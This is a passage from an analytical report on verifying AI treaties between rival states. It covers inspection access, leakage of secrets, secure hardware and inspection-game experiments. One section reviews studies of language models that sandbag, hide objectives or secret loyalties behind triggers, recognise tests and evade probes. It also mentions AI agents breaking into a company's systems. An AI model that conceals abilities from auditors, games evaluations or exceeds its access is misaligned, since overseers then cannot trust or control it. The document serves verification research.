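| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tied hands | Only if it uses its advantage | Yes, if the cost is large enough |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by holding back | Yes, if the cost is large enough |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive government would accept them too. It has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid a war, since it expects to gain from its advantage later. The other two work if the cost is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from using its advantage. For example, if that gain is 8, the prospect of losing 5 in reputation won't stop it.

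Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would restrain a state that no longer depended on others. One of their more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

By this reasoning, a state that opens its models to inspection normally loses the same secrets whether it later attacks or not, so the sacrifice alone doesn't prove that its intentions are good. But if the rival learns enough to prepare defences, the gain from attacking it might fall from 8 to 5, and the loss of reputation would then be enough to deter an attack. The same knowledge could also help the rival attack first, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

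Inspections can also change how likely a decisive advantage seems. Suppose the rival would lose 2 units from war and 10 from being overpowered, so it attacks if the chance of being overpowered is above 20 percent. If it thinks the United States has a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage and a 50 percent chance of using it once gained, the combined risk is 25 percent and the rival attacks. A test that lowered the first estimate to 35 percent would reduce the combined risk to 17.5 percent and prevent the war. A test that raised the estimate would make war more attractive, so a leading state might be wise to learn the result before it lets anyone else see it.

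Intentions can also change. In the same example, a rival that fully trusted the current government would still attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that an aggressive government would take over in time to use the advantage. Examining a model can't show who will control it in five years. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic promise between states can change their incentives when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest agree that reassurance would be very hard if a rival were sure of both the advantage and the hostile intent, but they think real governments would be much less certain.

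The United States could instead try to make an attack impossible, for instance by building models that lack the necessary abilities or reliably refuse to help. Its rival would have to verify this for every advanced model, declared or undeclared. Anyone who holds the weights can also easily train away refusals. A model that refuses to plan an attack during an examination might comply a month later, so the rival would need either repeated access or a way to confirm that the model in use is still the one it examined.

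## Measurements: what each depth of access detects and what it leaks

How much access two rival states would give each other depends on how much that access raises the probability of detection and the loss of secrecy. The small model of a leading and a trailing state used invented numbers for both. Researchers have since measured parts of the relationship between access and detection, usually by planting something in an AI model and having people or an AI agent look for it. They have mostly described the loss of secrecy without measuring it.

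### Can queries show that an ability is absent?

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than send queries and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

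White-box access makes the search for dangerous answers more efficient, because a model's gradients show which small changes to an input would make a given output more likely. An examiner can use them to work towards a dangerous answer instead of guessing at prompts. Fine-tuning can also bring back abilities that the developer had trained the model not to show.

Seth and Sankarapu point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that a model that hides a property during a test produces the same record as a model that never had it. They accept query tests as evidence that a model has some ability, but not as evidence that it lacks a catastrophic one. Examiners checking compliance with a treaty ceiling need evidence that the ability is absent.

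*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It treats them as the minimum access needed for an informative audit, with fewer risks than deeper access. It also argues that queries are useful because the answers reflect how the system would behave in practice. That last advantage is doubtful between rival states, because the inspected state might return answers that its model never gave.

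Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested a simple version of this trick. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two groups. They then trained a small neural network to judge whether a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the classifier's internals was decisive. These classifiers are tiny compared with a language model, so the result is better evidence of the kind of access examiners need than of how often they would succeed.

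### The blind audit of 2025

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different access then audited the model blind. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

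The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it rests on one model and one query-only team. The successful teams could also search the training data, which the query-only team lacked, so the audit can't show how much of their advantage came from access to the weights. It also gives no false-alarm rate, because the model did have something hidden to find.

### Finding a hidden ability

The experiment closest to a treaty inspection is about sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another team of three or four people examined them without knowing which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives,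 that might make them look suspicious.

In the first phase, the examiners had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly and declared Cedar the only one fit for deployment, although it was hiding abilities on many of the tests. In the second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

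Cedar was hard to catch because its makers had trained a large model to copy the answers of a real, weaker one, so its mistakes looked ordinary. But when the examiners trained it on a single correct example of a test task, its hidden performance came back. The team hadn't had time to try this on Oak, but later analysis found that one such example was enough there too. Training on examples from other tasks didn't work.

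The examiners held the weights, but this method needs only grey-box access, because they could have submitted the training example through an interface and retested the altered model. However, if the inspected state ran the interface, it could pretend to do the training, so the examiners would need a way to confirm that the training took place.

Taylor and colleagues distinguish detecting concealment from removing it. Examiners enforcing a ceiling mainly need to remove it. They can train the model briefly, test it again and compare the score with the ceiling, without having to prove that anyone hid anything.

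But they need a correct example of the forbidden task. In the experiment, the examples came from a stronger model. A trailing state wouldn't have a model stronger than its rival's, and its experts might not know how to do the task. If they did, submitting the example would show the rival how to do it.

Queries work better against cruder concealment. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies statistics from educational testing, where a pupil who fails easy questions but passes hard ones arouses suspicion. Its first test caught nearly all models that researchers had prompted to fail selectively, but only about a third of those prompted to underperform everywhere. A second test of 40 questions, which compares a model with its own past results, caught most of the rest. If a state had concealed an ability from the first inspection onward, inspectors would have no honest past results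 to use in the second test. A model like Cedar might well pass the first.

Queries can also tell models apart. Forty questions distinguished 99.5 percent of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models. Inspectors could use a check like this to find out whether a state had replaced a model after they examined it.

Written reasoning is less reliable evidence. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which leading models gave false reasoning and underperformed without alerting a monitor in 16 to 36 percent of attempts.

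### Finding a hidden behaviour

States might also want to know whether a model behaves in ways its owner hasn't disclosed, such as favouring one country. For detecting this, recent experiments give less support to the view that deeper access reveals more.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent using only queries. With this tool, a second model wrote the beginnings of many different texts and the examined model continued them.

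Tools that read or altered activations helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. No tool of any kind improved results on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in three families of models trained to keep a secret. When they forced a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is", a small auditing model guessed the secret more than 90 percent of the time in two of the three families. Information from the activations also helped the auditing model, but less.

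Ordinary queries may not be enough to get these results, because writing the start of a model's answer, or having it continue raw text, requires an interface that many customers never get. A state could grant "black-box access" but refuse to allow either. The treaty's definition of a query might then matter as much as the choice between black-box and grey-box access.

The agent was also poor at using internal information. For one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, the activations clearly indicated the right topic. On one version of the model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs through ordinary conversation, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with the best query tools. For other behaviours, though, the agent misread useful evidence. More skilled examiners might learn more from the same access.

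How researchers plant a secret also affects the results. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three families without mixing in unrelated conversations. This left such strong traces in the activations that internal tools appeared unrealistically effective.

Queries can completely miss a behaviour if it is narrow enough. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. The models did this in about 70 percent of the relevant conversations. Auditors using five query techniques, with 30 attempts each per model, never uncovered the loyalty unless they knew which politician it served, and knowing what kind of user triggered it wasn't enough.

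An AI monitor that read samples of the training data found the planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of it. For a violation like this, a state might learn more from its rival's training records than from the rival's model. Those records might also be what the rival most wants to protect.

### How often examiners accuse an honest model

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Studies of two other methods for examining internals report both. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small set of weights to train a model to describe what it has learned, and tests this on Cedar and Oak. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment that tested whether probes could separate deceptive responses from honest ones.

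| Method | Access | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five query techniques (Lamerton and Roger) | Queries | 0%, or up to 17% if auditors know the politician | 0% |
| First statistical test (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*) | Queries | 90–97% if selective, 35% if uniform | 10% |
| Blind examiners, first phase (Taylor and colleagues) | Queries and activations | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
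| Blind examiners, second phase (Taylor and colleagues) | The same, plus training | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 models |
| Added weights (*Introspection Adapters*) | Adding weights to the model | 33.0% of responses | 15.8% of responses |
| Deception probes (cited by Seth and Sankarapu) | Activations | 95–99% of responses | 1% of responses |

The rows don't form a single curve because the methods test for different things, and some rates are per response while others are per model. A method that flags a third of a sandbagging model's responses could still work well over hundreds of responses, provided that the rate for honest models stays near 16 percent.

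In both phases of the blind game, an honest model was more likely to look guilty than a sandbagging one. A state facing such examiners could therefore reduce its risk of accusation by cheating. If a false accusation harmed the state as much as a true one, no penalty would deter it from cheating. Five models are far too few to estimate the rates, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but the result shows that capable examiners can do this badly against a determined opponent.

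The probes' figures look far better, but the probes may not perform as well against such an opponent. Double negatives set off false alarms in the blind game. The team that prepared the models was not allowed to train them specifically to fool probes. No state would observe that restriction, and earlier research had shown that such training can work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes perform differently from model to model and do poorly on unfamiliar types of deception.

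### Models that recognise a test

Examiners want to know how a model behaves in real use, but they can observe it only during an examination. In experiments that Seth and Sankarapu review, models from several developers could distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, detection becomes harder at every depth of access.

Under black-box access, the examiner sees only the altered answers, and the probabilities available under grey-box access shift along with them. Even activations show only what a model is computing at that moment. When Cywiński and colleagues asked their models directly for the secret, the models could refuse without using it, so signs of the secret only sometimes appeared in the activations.

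Internal access partly helps, because an examiner can look for signs that the model recognizes the test. Researchers have trained probes to do this on a model with 70 billion weights. A positive result is a reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't show what the model would do outside it. Training on a correct example seems more robust, since it restored the hidden performance of both Cedar and Oak. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability might resist such training better than one that responds to a planted trigger.

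An inspected state could make its model hide a capability from inspectors even if the model hasn't learned to recognise tests. The model Oak concealed its hacking ability whenever its list of tools was indented by the usual four spaces, and revealed it when the list was indented by two. A state could build an equally inconspicuous trigger into its own software and leave it out of the copy that inspectors see.

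In the base case, white-box access finds 90 percent of violations, and deterring the trailing state requires a detection rate of at least 80 percent. White-box access would therefore no longer deter it if its models recognised and defeated more than one examination in nine. Deterring the leading state requires a detection rate of 40 percent, and it grants access that finds 60 percent, so it would remain deterred unless its models defeated more than one examination in three.

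### What queries and partial internals give away

Goyal and colleagues note that query access alone has been enough to distil leading models, extract some of their training data, infer some of their characteristics and get around their safeguards. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, so that the new model picks up some of the other's abilities.

How much an inspection leaks this way probably depends on the number and subject of its queries. To check the power-grid rule, examiners might run thousands of simulated attacks. The transcripts of the successful ones would be worked solutions to the task the treaty restricts, and the inspecting state could train its own model on them. It might not need to train one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a version of a model that does not refuse requests to help carry out a real cyberattack.

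Grey-box access makes a model easier to imitate. Taylor and colleagues trained Oak only on the words a weaker model produced, but trained Cedar to match the probabilities the weaker model assigned to every possible next word fragment. The probabilities gave a better training signal and helped the imitation carry over to many kinds of task. Copying a weak model is much easier than copying the best one, but a rival copying the best one would presumably also learn more from each query if it saw probabilities.

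Sometimes the same observation both exposes a violation and leaks a secret. One of the best query tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' study has the model write the user's side of a conversation. With it, the examiner found a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The model gave this away by inventing users who said they worked there, which also revealed a piece of its training data, where users said the same.

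Small differences in what an interface returns can also greatly change how much it leaks. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to be very dangerous, but that sharing the products of weights and activations might let an examiner reconstruct the weights. Both would count as grey-box access, so a treaty that specified only black-, grey- or white-box access would leave the potential loss of secrecy almost undetermined.

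### What full weights give away

An examiner who can copy the weights can keep the model and run it elsewhere. The inspected state can then no longer limit the number of queries, log them or end the inspection, and the examiner can search for weaknesses indefinitely.

Other models may share the copied model's weaknesses. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using openly available models, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. A state that handed over one declared model might therefore expose others it never showed to anyone. But a rival can also develop attacks on public models, so some of this danger exists without any inspection.

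Weights contain traces of the training data, though not the data itself. In work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training data much better than it could by questioning the model. An inspecting state with two successive versions of a rival's model might similarly learn something about what had changed between them.

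None of these studies measures both detection and leakage on the same models, let alone on a common scale. Goyal and colleagues' method could probably be adapted to measure both. They vary access, the number of queries and computing power, and record how well an auditor performs with each combination. Someone could give the same resources to a would-be copier and record how closely its model matches the original.

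### Where the curves jump

Detection doesn't appear to improve smoothly with deeper access. The clearest jump in detecting hidden abilities comes when examiners can train the model on a correct example. For hidden behaviours, the largest gains came from better kinds of query. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The first hidden layer that the auditor could see was crucial, while deeper access added little. More access did not always help detect unfamiliar kinds of lie.

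Leakage probably grows gradually as examiners get more answers and more detailed ones, then jumps when they can copy the weights. Copying by itself adds little to detection because, as Casper and colleagues note, examiners could do gradient searches, study activations and fine-tune the model through an interface.

An agreement becomes easier to reach if, as access deepens, detection rises sharply before leakage does. The example below uses invented numbers and divides grey-box access into two steps.

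| | Queries | Reading some internals | Fine-tuning through an interface | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Secrecy cost to the leading state | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Secrecy cost to the trailing state | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

As before, each state gains 5 from the agreement, and the deterrence thresholds are 0.4 for the leading state and 0.8 for the trailing one. Both states now concede the same access, fine-tuning through an interface, for net gains of 0.5 and 3, because no step on the curve falls between their thresholds. In the original base case, the trailing state had to open its models further than its rival did.

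A jump also makes the agreement more fragile. If the leading state's secrecy loss from fine-tuning were 5.5 instead of 4.5, the state would refuse to allow it. Its next-best offer would be to let examiners read some internals, which would detect only 30 percent of violations. The states couldn't compromise on a depth in between, because none would deter cheating.

The results for hidden behaviours suggest a different curve. Suppose examiners detected 58 percent of violations with good query tools, and deeper access did not raise that rate. The leading state would then concede only queries, at a secrecy cost of 1. No depth of access would deter the trailing state, whose gain from undetected cheating is four times its loss if caught. To reach an agreement, the states would have to bring that ratio below about 1.4 by choosing a rule that is less tempting to break or a heavier penalty.

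Goyal and colleagues find that auditors can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. Two states could bargain over all three, but extra queries also give the examiners more material for distillation, whereas extra computing power or time to analyse data they already hold reveals little more.

Companies have so far given much less access than these experiments assume, even to investigators from their own country. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues write that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

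## Techniques that confirm compliance while hiding the secret

A technique that makes violations easier to detect without exposing more secrets makes more agreements possible. In the small model of a leading and a trailing state, it could allow a deal that would otherwise fail. Nuclear researchers have worked on such techniques for decades, and several proposals for AI borrow from them.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

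If two states agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, each would worry that the other was dismantling fakes and keeping the real ones. Measuring the objects would show whether they were real, but it could also reveal the warhead's design, which would help a rival improve its defences. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, write that fear of revealing designs has kept states from using warhead authentication for more than fifty years.

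A zero-knowledge comparison is meant to convince an inspector that two objects are alike without revealing their properties. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a genuine warhead placed in front of a neutron beam adds 640 counts to a detector, a number the host keeps secret. The host secretly preloads two detectors with 360 counts each. The inspector then chooses which detector to use on a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and which to use on the object awaiting dismantlement. If both detectors end up at 1,000, the inspector has learned only a number that the two sides announced beforehand.

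A fake might add only 500 counts. The host could preload one detector with 500 to bring the total to 1,000, but it doesn't know which detector the inspector will use on the fake. Half the time the inspector will use the other one, and the detectors will read 1,140 and 860. After five rounds with freshly loaded detectors, the fake has about a 3 percent chance of passing. A real protocol would have to allow for random variation in the counts. The inspector also needs a genuine warhead as a reference, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile.

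Macdonald and Kemp list three tests for any such protocol. It must accept genuine warheads (completeness), reject fakes (soundness) and reveal no secrets (privacy). In the terms of the inspection models, a failure of completeness is a false alarm, and a failure of soundness is a missed violation. Soundness and privacy conflict because revealing more information makes fakes easier to spot.

A comparison can help show that two copies of an AI model are the same. It is less useful for checking whether a model stays within a limit on abilities, since there is no reference model that every permitted model should resemble.

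### Counting what an inspector learns

To compare protocols on privacy, Macdonald and Kemp propose measuring how much an inspection improves the accuracy of the inspector's beliefs. In the simplest case, the inspector assigns probability p₀ to the true value of a secret before the inspection and p₁ after it. The amount learned, in bits, is log₂(p₁/p₀), so each doubling of the probability counts as one bit.

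Suppose an AI treaty sets a ceiling on a test score. The inspecting state thinks its rival's model is equally likely to fall in any of sixteen score bands, eight below the ceiling and eight above. The model is in fact in one of the lower eight.

| What the inspection reports | Belief in the true band afterwards | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/16 | 0 |
| The model complies | 1/8 | 1 |
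| It complies and is in the correct half of the permitted range | 1/4 | 2 |
| The exact band | 1 | 4 |

The inspecting state needs only one bit of information to know whether its rival complies. An inspection that reports the exact band leaks three more bits.

The measure can also be negative. It would be −1 if a misleading result halved the inspector's belief in the true band. Shannon entropy, the standard alternative, measures how uncertain the inspector is, so growing confidence in a wrong answer also registers as learning. Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads whose owner disguised the readings with secret random additions. The inspector's estimates settled on a wrong value. The inspector kept learning according to the entropy measure, but the new measure fell in almost every case.

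The weapon owner has to guess what the inspector already believes. It can calculate a lower bound on the average leak without guessing, but there is no general upper bound. Suppose half of its warheads have design A and half have design B, and a measurement shows which design a warhead has. An inspector who knew these proportions would learn one bit on average from measuring one warhead, which is the lower bound. An inspector who thought that only one in eight had design A would learn about 1.6 bits on average, because the result would also correct a mistaken belief.

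A count of bits doesn't measure harm, because one sentence about a training method may contain far less information than a model's weights and still be worth more to a rival. Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the owner weight each secret by its importance and use the same weightings for every protocol it considers. The owner would probably keep these weightings private, since they would show a rival which secrets it values most.

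### Declaring everything, revealing it piece by piece

Negotiations can stall before any inspection begins because a full declaration of sites reveals sensitive information. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all of its nuclear sites at the outset, but that list could serve as a list of targets if the talks collapsed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes a way for a state to commit to the whole list at once and reveal it site by site.

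The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find two files that give the same string. A state can therefore publish the string now and the file later, and anyone can check that the two match. The file should include a random number, because otherwise a rival could hash its guesses about a site and see whether any matched.

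Philippe and colleagues describe how North Korea could commit to a full declaration but reveal its sites one at a time, which a single hash of the whole declaration would not allow. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over a map of the country and create an entry for each point. Perhaps 100 to 200 entries describe a site, and the rest state that nothing is there. The state hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It publishes only that last hash. To reveal a site, it shows the entry and the 18 neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the published one, while the other entries stay hidden.

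An entry can also have layers. The outer layer might give a storage site's type and status, while an inner layer, which the state opens just before inspectors arrive, might give the number of warheads at the site.

The hash proves only that the state hasn't changed its declaration since publishing it. Inspectors still have to check whether the declaration is true, and how reliable their check is depends largely on who picks the sites. If 15 of 150 declared sites had false entries, a random selection of ten would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. If the state chose the order, it could show inspectors ten accurately declared sites first.

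Challenge inspections test whether the list is complete. If the United States suspected an unlisted site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would open the entry for those coordinates. If the site had been declared, it could wait its turn for inspection; otherwise, inspectors would go there at once. The more North Korea expected the United States to find omitted sites, the more reason it would have to list everything from the start.

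The scheme is only as secure as its hash functions. Researchers have found ways to make two files with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. A state that could do this with the scheme's function might be able to prepare two declarations and decide later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining functions chosen by each side, so that the commitment stays secure as long as either function does.

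An AI state could build the same kind of tree from its data centres, training runs and models. It could commit to a model's weights and training records on the first day, show only test results, and open the tree's inner layers if inspectors found something the state couldn't explain. It would then be unable to rewrite its records once suspicion arose. A rival would find it harder to test whether the state had declared everything, because it can challenge a point on a map but can't locate an undeclared model that way. The grid would therefore work better for data centres than for the models and training runs inside them. Staged disclosures also can't be reversed, so if the agreement collapsed halfway, the rival would keep whatever it had already seen.

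### Testing weights that the examiner never sees

For the tests themselves, the usual proposal is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs a program while hiding its data even from the chip's owner. A test might run as follows:

1. Both states read and approve the program that will carry out the test.
2. The inspected state supplies its model's weights in encrypted form, and the inspecting state supplies its test questions the same way.
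3. The chip decrypts both internally and runs the test. It signs the result, together with a hash of the program, using a private key built into the chip.
4. Only the agreed result leaves the protected area, and the chip deletes everything else.

Hiding the questions matters as much as hiding the weights, because a state that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. A sealed environment would also let the inspecting state train the model on a worked example of a forbidden task without showing the example to its rival. Training on a worked example restored hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiment.

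Tests that involve fine-tuning a model or examining its internals would be much harder to arrange than a list of questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that it would be complicated to specify which code may run and what the examiners may learn. It suggests that human inspectors in a data centre both sides trust might handle such tests better. More speculatively, the two states could build an AI examiner together.

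Even a one-word result can reveal secret information if the inspecting state chooses the questions freely. In the example with sixteen score bands, it could find the exact band with four yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the score is in the upper half. The states would have to hide the weights and also agree on the questions or limit their number.

The inspecting state also needs to know that the model it tested is the one its rival uses. The chip can hash the weights and the code that runs them, once during the test and again in deployment, so that the inspecting state can compare the hashes. Developers often adjust a model between testing and release, and changing even one weight changes the hash. A secure log of changes could show that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one. Matching hashes don't rule out a trigger hidden in the software around the model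 unless the hash also covers that software. Inspectors can check that the model came from a declared training run by having part of the run repeated and comparing the resulting weights.

All of this depends on the chip being secure. A state that extracted the private key could sign false results, and it would have unlimited time to try with the chip in its own laboratory. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia did not design the secure mode of its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. They also know of no way to examine an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical. So even if inspectors took dozens of chips apart and found nothing wrong, they could not be sure that the others were sound.

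### What secure hardware does to a seller's secrets

The closest published model of how such hardware affects disclosure comes from business. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes an inventor whose idea would be worth more with an investor's help. The investor won't pay without seeing the idea but could then use it without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing.

Suppose the idea is worth 10 with investment and 4 without. If the inventor keeps it secret, he or she gets 4 and the investor gets nothing. Now suppose each side sends an AI agent into a sealed environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the whole idea, the investor's agent evaluates it, and the two bargain. The hardware releases the idea and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they don't. The agents split the gain of 6 evenly, so the inventor gets 7 and the investor 3, which makes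 full disclosure the inventor's best choice.

This holds only for ideas below a certain value, because the companies running the hardware might steal the idea. Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among five providers so that any three could reconstruct it. They assume that colluding providers have a 4.4 percent chance of being caught and that each would lose $7.5 billion if caught. Under these assumptions, which they call "somewhat ad hoc", theft doesn't pay if the secret is worth less than about $1 billion. An inventor with a more valuable idea reveals only as much of it as the hardware can protect.

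The same basic logic applies to rival states, and their problem is easier in one way because an inspection can end with only a verdict, while a sale gives the buyer the secret. A state that refuses white-box access for fear of theft might grant it inside a sealed environment, as the inventor does.

The $1 billion limit on the secret's value is a bigger problem, because a government might value its best model's weights at far more, and the threat of lost cloud revenue wouldn't deter a rival government or companies under its orders. By the same formula, protecting a secret worth $50 billion would require a penalty of about $360 billion for each provider. Better detection would help more than larger penalties. If the underlying chance of detecting a breach were 5 percent instead of the assumed 0.5 percent, the limit would rise to about $13 billion. This is a reason for both states to guard and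 monitor the hardware.

Partial disclosure also doesn't work well for AI models. An inventor can show part of an idea and be paid for that part, but a test for a forbidden ability generally requires the whole model. If a state's weights were too valuable for the hardware to protect, the state might have to refuse the test altogether.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer full disclosure inside sealed hardware to cryptographic proofs of selected facts, because an inspecting state with a fixed list of questions will miss any ability it didn't think to ask about. Some proofs also give away too much, since learning that something is possible can speed up a rival. Their example is the Manhattan Project, where confirming a controlled chain reaction would have steered competing programmes away from dead ends. Confirming that an AI model complies would reveal little of this kind, but finding that it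 had crossed the ceiling would show the rival that the ability was within reach.

Errors are also more dangerous between states, because a false finding of cheating could end a treaty. In the business model, a cap on the investor's budget limits how much a mistaken agent can lose.

### How ready the technology is

The main assessments come from the Oxford-led team of Harack and colleagues and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI. The two groups overlap in membership, as MIRI's Aaron Scher took part in both the Oxford study and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

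*Mechanisms* rates proof that the tested and deployed models are the same as moderately feasible, and estimates that it will take one to four years. It describes the problem as nearly solved in theory, but says it is unclear whether existing chips can be made secure enough or whether states would need new ones. It is more pessimistic about the tests themselves, because a sealed environment can protect a test but does not make it better at finding hidden abilities.

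Harack and colleagues describe a design with two sites. The inspected state's own data centre produces a stream of hashes of its work. The state later sends the underlying data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre, where a program confirms that the data match the hashes, checks them against the rules and reports the result. The hashes could come from secure features already on some chips, or from special networking equipment that records all traffic. Focused work might produce such equipment in as little as several months, although its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. Harack and colleagues think that about five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable.

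The design can also give the inspecting state some leverage. Hardware could lock a newly trained model with two keys, one held by each state, so that its owner couldn't use it until it passed inspection. The inspecting state could abuse this by withholding its key from a compliant model. The design also can't fully verify systems that use the internet while they work, as many AI agents do, because data can enter and leave through the outside tools they use.

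In a newer MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya instead advises researchers to largely give up on advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. He writes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

His alternative is to have machines check one another. Simple devices on the network cables send the inspecting state hashes of all traffic, and that state later picks some of the traffic at random to examine. The selected data go to a closed room inside the inspected state's facility, which contains at least three sets of computers from separate suppliers, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. All run the same check, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs agree. The inspecting state's computers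 process the secrets but can't send them out, because its rival's computers would have to produce the same message.

| | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|
| Where the checks run | A neutral data centre that both states have verified | A closed room in the inspected state's own facility |
| Whether secret data leave that facility | Yes, encrypted | No, not even encrypted |
| What protects the checks | Secure chip features, inspection and monitoring | Independent computers that check one another, and physical monitoring |
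| Time needed | A few years | Weeks or months, as a design goal |

The two designs are more similar than the table suggests. Both use hashes and network equipment and require close physical monitoring, and Harack and colleagues, like Cankaya, doubt that today's secure chips would withstand attacks by a capable state. The main difference is whether to improve those chips or avoid relying on them. Cankaya's approach seems better suited to a leading state that would never let its weights leave the building, but that state would have to accept its rival's computers inside.

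Even infrequent random checks can deter violations. If inspectors re-ran one computing job in 10,000, a state that ran 20,000 forbidden jobs would have about an 86 percent chance of having at least one examined. The checks would probably miss a violation that needed only a few jobs, or anything the state ran in a hidden data centre.

Cankaya's timetable is a requirement he sets for the design, not a forecast based on a working system. He presents the paper as a draft for others to criticise and says its analysis of possible attacks is under-developed. Engineers have built some of the parts, but he writes that the network devices still need engineering validation and testing against attack.

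Faults would cause problems even in a finished system. A mismatch between two computers could mean cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray, and a state that expected its rival to excuse mismatches as malfunctions would worry less about being caught cheating. The inspecting state could also spy by making its own computer give a wrong answer on purpose, which would block a result and so signal one bit of secret information to the outside. Cankaya proposes that the two states agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

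## Laboratory experiments: whether people play as the models predict

The classical one-period game predicts that a heavier penalty reduces inspections but does not change the violation rate. This prediction holds only if both sides respond fairly precisely to each other's incentives, which real people may not do. Experimenters have tested it by paying people to play the game.

### Theft under a light and a heavy penalty

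The most direct test is Rauhut (2009), *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, in which 196 students played a game of theft and inspection at the University of Leipzig. They first earned money in a knowledge quiz, then spent 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. In each round a computer randomly matched two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could take money from the other, which gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. Each inspector was responsible for one potential thief. Inspecting cost 5 points and always exposed a theft, which earned the inspector 10 points.

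In the experiment reported in *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut 2006), a thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Each point was worth 10 cents to a thief, so a successful theft earned 50 cents and the heavier penalty took away €2.50.

Theft is profitable on average as long as the chance of inspection is below 5/6 (83 percent) under the light penalty, or 5/25 (20 percent) under the heavy one. In equilibrium, inspectors should therefore inspect at those rates. The theft rate should be 50 percent under both penalties, because at that rate inspections earn back their cost on average.

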